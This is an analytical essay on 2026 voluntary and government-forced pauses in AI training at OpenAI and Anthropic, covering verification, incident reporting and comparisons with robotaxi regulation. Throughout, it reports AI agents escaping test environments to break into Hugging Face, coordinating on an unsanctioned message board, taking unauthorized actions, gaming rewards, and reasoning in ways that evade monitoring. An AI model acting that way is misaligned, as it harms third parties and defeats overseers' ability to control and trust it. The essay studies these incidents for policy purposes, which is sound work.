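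Favaro and Clark argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development so that safety research and society could keep up. Fortune reported this as a call for a global pause, which goes further than what they wrote. Anthropic proposed to help build the means for a pause and expected to join one if other leading developers verifiably paused too.

Such a pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Favaro and Clark thought this would be harder than checking on nuclear weapons, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and its inputs have many other uses. Anyone who secretly continued could also take the lead. They wanted any agreement to settle "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic's own policy leaves much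 the same questions largely for Anthropic to decide.

They acknowledged that one lab could pause immediately, but said this "accomplishes much less", since it would change who was in front without starting the wider discussion that the world needs. In Gan's model, described in the previous section, one lab's near-total pause reduced the risk of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as a rule for everyone, which supports the claim that pausing alone accomplishes less. But that is still a substantial reduction, so the model does not support the stronger argument in Anthropic's policy that pausing alone could leave the world less safe.

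Williams and Freund disagree with the second part. They think a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled that it considered the risks serious, and could have pushed others to deal with the collective problem. The effect is hard to predict, because governments might respond to a costly warning or might watch another company take the lead. But a lab that wants an international agreement has some reason to try the most convincing signal it can send.

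### Is Anthropic's position self-serving?

A pause that stopped every lab would suit whichever lab was ahead, and a promise to join one requires nothing of a lab until the others agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued for suspicion on commercial grounds, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. He also questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, an objection that holds even if Amodei is sincere.

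Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), accused Anthropic of inconsistency within a week of the June statement. He argued that if the lab with the best model wanted to slow self-improvement, it should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, and his plan might not produce one, since rivals could use the model to build a better one. But Anthropic could have restricted its own use of the model, as he suggested, without anyone else's agreement.

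Amodei's reply rests mainly on Anthropic's record. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the company had pressed for regulation even when critics accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added that it had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first and because he believes that AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

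In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company. He objects more to its strategy of leading the field to raise everyone's safety standards, because a leader also pushes rivals to build powerful AI faster.

Amodei has a better answer to Karpf's question about who should set the pace. He wants Congress to require outside testing and limit how fast AI can improve itself, and he suggested that a federal body could decide when a pause is warranted. Anthropic would also have to obey such a law, and could not rewrite it as it rewrote its own policy. The rules might still favour a company that already meets most of them, which is a reason to examine the details closely but not to reject the idea.

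Anthropic still wants the law to require a longer pause than it plans to take itself. Amodei proposed that labs should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic's own trial of the idea will last 14 days per model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The difference is consistent with Anthropic's argument that a lab acting alone can exercise only limited restraint, but also with the suspicion that Anthropic will restrain itself only when it gives up little by doing so.

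## What AI labs did in 2026: the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, although no regulator had ordered them to. Most of the pauses lasted days or weeks, and none covered all of a lab's work. Outsiders can't see the training, so almost everything the public knows about these pauses comes from the labs.

### Anthropic's repairs in the spring

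In February Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model because the model had learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, for example by piling up disclaimers to score well on honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this episode and a much longer interruption in April.

By the spring, Anthropic was building training environments (the tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning) faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after repairing them. The freeze did not cover training itself, so models could presumably keep learning from the environments that worked.

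Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Criteria like these make it harder for a team to return too soon. But Anthropic did not publish them, and the public apparently learned of the freeze only four months later.

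### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately stopped using its frontier models for research tasks in which they could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code and then decided task by task what else could restart, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

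On 7 August OpenAI announced its partial pause of work on Astra, an unreleased model that might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. Astra was not involved in the break-in. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. The same week, OpenAI employee Michael Dalton told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

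OpenAI disclosed two further pauses on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

The Hugging Face break-in was clearly part of what prompted OpenAI's new safeguards. OpenAI's announcement named it alongside the Astra results as a reason for urgency, and the first restrictions had immediately followed the break-in. OpenAI nevertheless told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that researchers were worried because the problem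 was apparently "more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought.

OpenAI resumed work in stages, as the car companies had. It first moved safety and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) to the more secure systems. By 18 August it had restarted some Astra work but still had a significant number of tasks to move. Before starting its largest run, OpenAI planned to train on a smaller scale, test its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. It did not specify a test that the models had to pass or name an outside judge. It is unclear when, or whether, the largest run has started.

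### The price of monitoring

OpenAI used the pause to expand the automated monitoring of its models. The new system checks a model's internal activity as it works and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This trigger is much more specific than those either lab gave for its larger pauses, but outsiders can't see the alarms or how staff respond.

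OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, about 20 of every 120 would go to monitoring, so OpenAI could do about 17% less of the monitored work. Over a year, that is a loss of about two months' work, roughly four times the loss from the two-week pause, at least for the work that is monitored. OpenAI can buy more chips to make up for this, but it would have to keep paying for the monitoring after the pause ends.

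### Anthropic pauses in the same weeks

In late July and early August, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorized actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for "several weeks". When Anthropic disclosed these measures on 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments remained paused until Anthropic could review them by hand or update its monitoring.

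According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic publicly maintained on 19 August that its guardrails prevent behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But if "several weeks" means at least three, Anthropic must have started its own pause by about 10 August. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported the change of position in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Anthropic told them that it had needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. It could have said so on 19 August, when the public was wrongly comparing it favourably with OpenAI, which had paused.

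Anthropic had good grounds for pausing reinforcement learning in particular. It suspected that faulty training environments had contributed to the incidents, and tested this by training a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could be exploited. In simulations, the resulting model attacked computer systems and tampered with its own rewards to get a high score. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

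Ordinary training probably has a smaller effect than the training in this experiment, because Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws. But the experiment shows that this stage can make a model more dangerous, so pausing it can prevent some of that danger from developing.

The April freeze was meant to remove faulty environments, and Anthropic suspects that it prevented worse incidents. But the company admitted that its checks had missed some of these environments, and that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Waymo's June software repair wasn't enough either, as its cars later entered closed freeway lanes again.

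### OpenAI stops again in September

OpenAI's second pause is easy to misdate, because the company announced it days after the incident behind it and took weeks to report the restart:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses other incidents from the summer; it announces the pause within hours |
| 1 October | The pause ends |
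| 23 October | OpenAI reports that training has resumed |

In the other incidents, agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, so KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* presented the pause as a response to a series of rogue agents. A month later, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the pause to the research model's internet access in September.

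The pause lasted 11 days if OpenAI stopped on the day of the incident, or about six days if it stopped when it made the announcement. It seemed to the public to last about four weeks, because OpenAI reported the restart 22 days after training had resumed. A lab could use such a gap to exaggerate its caution. OpenAI corrected the record itself, but outsiders had no independent way to tell that training was running again.

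The scope was broader than in the summer because OpenAI also stopped using its most advanced models internally. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI had tightened its security controls and barred internet access during frontier training by the time it reported the restart. An inspector could check the internet ban but not OpenAI's confidence, which was the only condition the public had in September.

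OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, which is probably realistic. The statement suggests that OpenAI treats pausing as a routine response to faults, much as Waymo does, rather than an emergency measure.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model before starting pretraining.

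In September, a writer known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, had urged the labs to slow down "proactively" next time, before losing control of a model (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic's delay is the closest any lab came to slowing down proactively in 2026, and the only stop either lab is known to have made at the pretraining stage.

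Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company did not say how much progress would be enough. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that the delay left the company's existing models on sale.

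A postponed start is even harder to verify than a halted run. Few people outside Anthropic knew when it had planned to start training, and large training runs can be delayed for ordinary reasons, such as late chips. But Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety-related work. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thought that this and other sacrifices meant that Anthropic had announced more than a delay. A transfer of this size would be hard to fake, because many employees would know if it hadn't happened.

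The delay sets Anthropic back further than it would have a year earlier. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, six weeks of work produces as much progress as about 12 weeks did a year earlier. Anthropic won't lose all of that progress, since its researchers can keep improving their methods before the training run begins.

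### The pauses side by side

OpenAI or Anthropic moved first in every one of these cases. The table gives the other four facts used earlier to describe the car companies' pauses:

| Pause in 2026 | Trigger | Scope | Length | Public resumption condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments | Changes to those environments | About a month | None at the time |
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face break-in | Research tasks with code or internet access | Varied by task | None at the time |
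| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra's possible cyber capabilities | Astra work with inadequate security | Partly in force on 18 August | Stricter security controls |
| OpenAI, by 18 August | Break-in and Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | None until it was over |
| OpenAI, from August | Break-in and Astra | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Unknown | More evidence of alignment, with no test named |
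| Anthropic, August | Claude's unauthorized actions | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments | None until most training had resumed |
| OpenAI, September | Research model's internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models | 11 days at most | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | None | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

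In half of these cases, the public learned the condition for resuming only after the pause was over or nearly over. The condition for Astra was the clearest. On 7 August OpenAI listed the kinds of controls it wanted, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection against theft. An outsider with access to OpenAI's systems could have checked for these. Like the car companies that paused first, OpenAI still decided for itself when it had done enough.

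### When the government ordered a withdrawal

The US government forced one stop that year. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI also limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

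The forced withdrawal took a model away from customers, which none of the voluntary pauses did. Customers could see it immediately, and Anthropic presumably lost revenue from the start. Anthropic also had no power to end it. A training pause sets back a lab's future progress, which is harder to measure than lost revenue and easier to recover if the lab later works faster.

The car cases suggested that stops started by public authorities last longer than voluntary ones. The export-control stop lasted longer than OpenAI's two-week pause but less than half as long as Anthropic's planned delay. One case is too few to show that AI is different, and the government's aims in using export controls may have had little in common with the California DMV's.

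The order also affects how to interpret the pauses that followed. The labs had just seen the government remove two leading models from the market, and in August the administration was still working out how to evaluate models before release. OpenAI therefore had reason to slow Astra down and tell the White House about it even if it thought the model was safe. As in the theory's simple decision rule, a pause is weaker evidence of concern when it may also prevent a forced suspension.

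### Did the labs lose ground?

Both labs described slowing down as a substantial sacrifice. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman said in September that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote of "a real competitive cost". Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

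These claims are plausible, but the labs have an interest in making them, because a pause is more convincing if it sets the lab back. Their later results show little sign that they fell behind.

OpenAI released Astra by 4 September, four weeks after announcing that Astra might be critically dangerous. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand was so high that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Customers had evidently not left during the pause. On 29 September, during its second pause, OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

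Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the same time as Astra. The timing reveals little about how much the pause hurt Anthropic, because the model had probably finished training some time before, as the LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argued. Any harm would be more likely to appear in the two labs' later models, which came out in November and were among the strongest available.

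One test of these later models is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles on which frontier models had scored below 1% in March. On the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to two reviews by Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%.

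Their rivals were in different positions:

- **xAI:** In November Elon Musk admitted that its unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as International Business Times UK reported. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months.
- **Chinese labs:** Alibaba claimed in November that Qwen4-Max rivalled the American leaders, according to Bloomberg. But the best Chinese models that anyone can download were still some months behind.
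- **Google:** Its Gemini 4 was also among the strongest public models. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land. Much of that growth must have come before the pauses.

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused during some of the same weeks in August, so neither had much chance to get ahead of the other. We therefore can't tell from their results what would happen to a lab that paused alone. The best comparison would be a lab that had a similar incident and kept training. Google and Meta both had incidents in 2026, but it is unclear whether either slowed down.

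The pauses also left much of the labs' research running. OpenAI's two-week pause, for example, covered only reinforcement learning. METR calculated from OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining results had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. When progress is that fast, a lab loses more with each week it pauses, but the effect of a two-week pause can also be harder to see.

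### What investors made of it

Both labs were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share sales when they paused in the summer. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors evidently didn't see its summer pause as a serious handicap. The sale doesn't show how they viewed the pretraining delay, because Anthropic announced that 11 days later.

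Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of that announcement. The forum post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* had imagined that a pause might cost the company $2 billion of its value per day, but in that much more drastic scenario, Anthropic would use up its lead over its rivals while it tried to make its models safe. The rise makes it unlikely that investors saw a six-week delay as a disaster, but a single day's rise, less than two weeks after the shares began trading, can't show that they welcomed it.

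The incidents may prove more expensive than the pauses. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face break-in foreseeable. OpenAI would have faced the risk of a lawsuit whether or not it had paused training. The pause might help its defence, although a court could also ask why the company hadn't strengthened its safeguards earlier.

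Pausing may also help a lab compete for staff. Siddiqui linked OpenAI's new caution partly to resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Amodei argues that rivals tend to copy a responsible practice once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. He isn't a neutral source, since he is describing his own company's strategy. But many of the people who train frontier models worry about safety, and if they left because a lab ignored their concerns, it could lose more work than it would in a two-week pause.

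### How much a short pause can prove

Critics can point out that the labs could pause without much harm to their businesses. They kept selling their existing models, continued other research and released new models soon afterwards. Another break-in could have damaged the planned share sales, so a purely self-interested company might have stopped too. The pauses may also have left less computing power idle than it seemed, because OpenAI was short of capacity for its customers in September and pausing training can free some chips to serve them.

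On the day Astra's release became controversial, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, argued in *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026) that the company could not be trusted. He cited a new safety problem, that Astra could do far more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI had just used its pause to expand monitoring that relies partly on written reasoning. Releasing such a model within weeks is a good reason to doubt how far safety concerns determined the schedule.

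Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, was more positive. He told Nolan that the pauses were "a good first step" but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad-hoc decisions to slow down". His objection would apply even if both labs were sincere, since rivals and the public still couldn't predict when either would pause next.

In the labs' defence, even a short pause can be durable if it lasts until the fault is fixed. Both labs also kept their riskiest work paused after most training had resumed, which would be odd if they had stopped only for publicity, because the headlines were about the pause as a whole. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says that neither lab fully paused, but that there was "substantial pausing" of the parts they couldn't trust.

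That defence is convincing for the scope of the pauses but less so for their length. OpenAI had to pause again within weeks of its first pause, and Anthropic had overhauled its training environments only three months before its July disclosures. Either the labs restarted before they had found all the important faults, or more capable models created new ones faster than the labs could fix them. In either case, a company can restart too early even when it acts in good faith.

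The pauses are therefore fairly good evidence that both labs will give up a few weeks of some training when they see a specific danger, but poor evidence that either would give up its lead. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing for similarly capable models elsewhere, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency". That urgency is a reason both to fix the safeguards quickly and to restart training as soon as possible.

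Anthropic's delay will be a better test in January. If Anthropic's security and alignment work is behind schedule, the company will have to either extend the delay, as it has promised, or start the training run while its competitors train their own models.

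## Which lessons carry over from cars to AI labs

Waymo can't return to California's freeways until the state's DMV is satisfied with its cars, whereas Anthropic only has to satisfy itself before starting its next training run in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the best analogy for AI, for now, is to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly.

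### Can outsiders see the stop?

A pause in training is harder for outsiders to see than a pause in driverless service. When Cruise parked its driverless cars, riders could no longer book them and people in San Francisco could see that they were gone. If a lab pauses a training run, customers can still use its existing models, and its chips probably move to other work, so its data centres may use as much electricity as before. OpenAI took 22 days to report that its September pause had ended, and there is no sign that anyone outside the company had noticed.

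A lab's pause is therefore less credible than a car company's. It is also less likely to last, because the lab could end it early without embarrassment. Secrecy protects a lab that pauses quietly, since rivals can't exploit a pause they don't know about, but it would also let a lab cheat on a joint pause.

Outsiders sometimes notice an incident when AI agents reach other people's computers. OpenAI has said it learned of the July break-in only when Hugging Face reported it, according to the California Attorney General's November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the company. In September Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, according to KQED. When agents misbehave only on the lab's own computers, outsiders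 don't see it.

### Does anyone hold a permit to withdraw?

No American agency issues permits for training runs. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), pointed out that no law explicitly stops a company from letting its AI improve itself indefinitely. The export controls the government used against Anthropic in June removed two models from the market but did not suspend a training permit.

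In the simple decision rule, most of the benefit of pausing came from avoiding a forced suspension. A lab that doesn't face that threat should pause less often, and for less time, than a car company facing the same danger. But when a lab does pause, the pause is better evidence that it is concerned about the danger, because it has less reason to pause just to avoid a forced suspension.

Amodei's June proposal would give the government power to block or reverse a model's release. Outside testers would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He patterned the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

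This power would resemble the DMV's control over commercial deployment, but it wouldn't cover much of the danger that led to the 2026 pauses. A car on a closed track can't hit a pedestrian in the street, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. A regulator modeled on the DMV would therefore also need authority over training and internal testing. The speed limits on self-improvement that Amodei proposed in November would be a step in that direction.

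### How soon must a company report an incident?

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The table compares this rule with NHTSA's crash reporting order and with a law that Anthropic has proposed, as described by The Decoder:

| | NHTSA's order | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | Crashes that involve a death, a hospital visit, a pedestrian, a cyclist, an airbag or a tow truck; many lesser crashes monthly | Injury or death from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Serious security incidents |
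| Deadline | Five days for the more serious crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days |

The difference in what counts as an incident matters more than the difference in reporting deadlines. A robotaxi company must report a collision with a cyclist who rides away unhurt. A lab whose agents break into another company without injuring anyone may not have to report it under SB 53, unless the incident involved deception that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the lab could dispute whether it did.

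The 15 days also start only when the lab discovers the incident, so a lab with poor monitoring has longer to report it. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

NHTSA publishes much of the crash data it receives, but California's SB 53 exempts AI incident reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. A lab therefore has more time than a car company to decide, out of public view, whether an incident justifies a pause. Stricter rules would help, but they wouldn't guarantee full disclosure, since Cruise filed its federal crash reports without mentioning that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

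### Who bears the harm, and who can sue?

A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi usually knows which company to sue. Cruise reportedly paid $8 million to the woman its car dragged. Victims of an AI agent may not know that it was in their systems or whose it was, and many other organizations may have to spend money defending their own systems. A lab is therefore likely to bear a smaller share of the harm it causes than a robotaxi company does, which gives it less reason to pause.

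A state can sue on behalf of everyone affected. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

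Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped, although it had assured the public that it monitored such tests constantly.

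OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published. Other labs have had similar incidents, but that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

The court could act as an outsider with the power to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate, which OpenAI's pauses lacked. But courts are slow. California sued about four months after the break-in, whereas the DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after its crash. The suit could also discourage promises to pause. If courts penalize a lab for breaking its public assurances, its lawyers may advise it to give fewer.

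Cruise's experience suggested that concealment could hurt a company more than the crash did. This lesson applies less to labs. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public or redacted material. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Even if the allegations are true, OpenAI has no training permit to lose, so it can keep working while the case continues.

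### Are the rivals local or worldwide?

When a robotaxi company pauses, a rival needs permits and cars in the same city to take its customers. Waymo took months to fill the gap Cruise left in San Francisco. An AI customer can often switch to another lab's model the same day, from almost anywhere. But a training pause leaves the lab's current models on sale, so customers have little reason to switch until the lab's next model is late. A short pause should therefore be easier for a lab than for a robotaxi company, but a long pause should be harder.

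The California DMV had authority over both Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco, so it could have imposed the same rule on each. In theory, a common rule for AI labs would achieve far more than one lab's pause, but it would be much harder to establish because no single authority covers the leading labs in the United States and China.

Labs have a stronger reason than car companies to stop after someone else's accident. Amodei argued in September that every frontier lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Most car companies carried on after Uber's crash, which turned out to have much to do with faults in Uber's own programme. In 2026, several labs found that their agents had broken into real systems during tests, so they had good reason to suspect that they shared a weakness.

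### Reviewers inside the labs

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who called the summer's pauses a good first step, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Pacing is predictable if others know in advance what will make a lab slow down or stop, and verifiable if an outsider can check that it has. Ad hoc pauses don't meet either condition. Pennsylvania provided a modest outside check on Uber's return by reviewing the company's documents, and California is applying a stricter check to Waymo. Independent reviewers could carry out similar checks at an AI lab.

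After the break-in, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Both evidently had access to detailed records of the incident. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Redwood attributed the behaviour to the pursuit of high scores rather than to a longer-term scheme. But both groups were investigating the incident, and neither is known to have checked when OpenAI stopped training or whether it was ready to resume.

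Reviewers who work inside a lab could check this by looking at its records and talking to its engineers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Amodei compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

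Anthropic can also require METR to remove sensitive findings. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

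Redactions may matter less when reviewers are checking whether a lab has paused. A reviewer can confirm that a training run stopped on a certain date without revealing how the run worked. Still, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information as commercially sensitive. Before a pause, the lab and its reviewers would need to agree that the reviewers could publish the dates.

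It is much harder to judge whether a lab is ready to restart. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was willing to criticize Anthropic, but it had no power to stop anything.

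In September the leaders of major AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) reports that it isn't legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

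Anthropic's proposed law would be stronger. Within six months of the rules taking effect, each covered lab would need at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. Uber and Cruise both chose the firms that reviewed them, but under the proposed law, a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop labs from choosing the most lenient one.

### Published conditions and computing records

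If a lab published its conditions for resuming, outsiders could check whether it met them before restarting. The DMV's order to Waymo names the hazards its cars must handle. A lab could likewise promise not to resume until outside testers have repeatedly tried and failed to get its agents to break out of their test environment.

Such a test would need to be very large. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeded, testers could be 95% confident only that the true escape rate was below about 1%. A 1% rate would still mean about 1,000 escapes in 100,000 runs. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. And if the lab writes its own condition, it can choose an easy one or change it later, as Anthropic has changed its safety policy.

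An AI lab's reports of computing use would be the closest equivalent to a car company's mileage reports. They could show that the lab had stopped using a large block of chips for training, just as California's trip data can show that a company has stopped giving paid robotaxi rides.

A lab's total computing use would reveal little about whether it had paused training, though. Suppose a lab uses 40,000 chips for training and 60,000 to serve customers. If it pauses training and uses all 40,000 to serve customers instead, it is still using 100,000 chips. Outsiders would need a breakdown by purpose, which only the lab can easily supply. A cloud company that rents chips to the lab could confirm how many were busy but not necessarily what they were doing.

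Computing records would probably work better for checking pauses in pretraining than in reinforcement learning. A large pretraining run keeps many closely connected chips busy for weeks or months. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is the model attempting tasks, which can look a lot like serving customers. Records would therefore be more useful for checking Anthropic's current delay than the summer's pauses, most of which involved reinforcement learning.

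No single method of verification would be enough. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes the science of verification as still "nascent". The most promising combination is probably a published condition, computing records broken down by purpose, and reviewers inside the lab who can check both.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Many lab employees want help with this problem. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By mid-September nearly 1,400 had signed.

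The letter asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues that society may need more time to deal with new risks, but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

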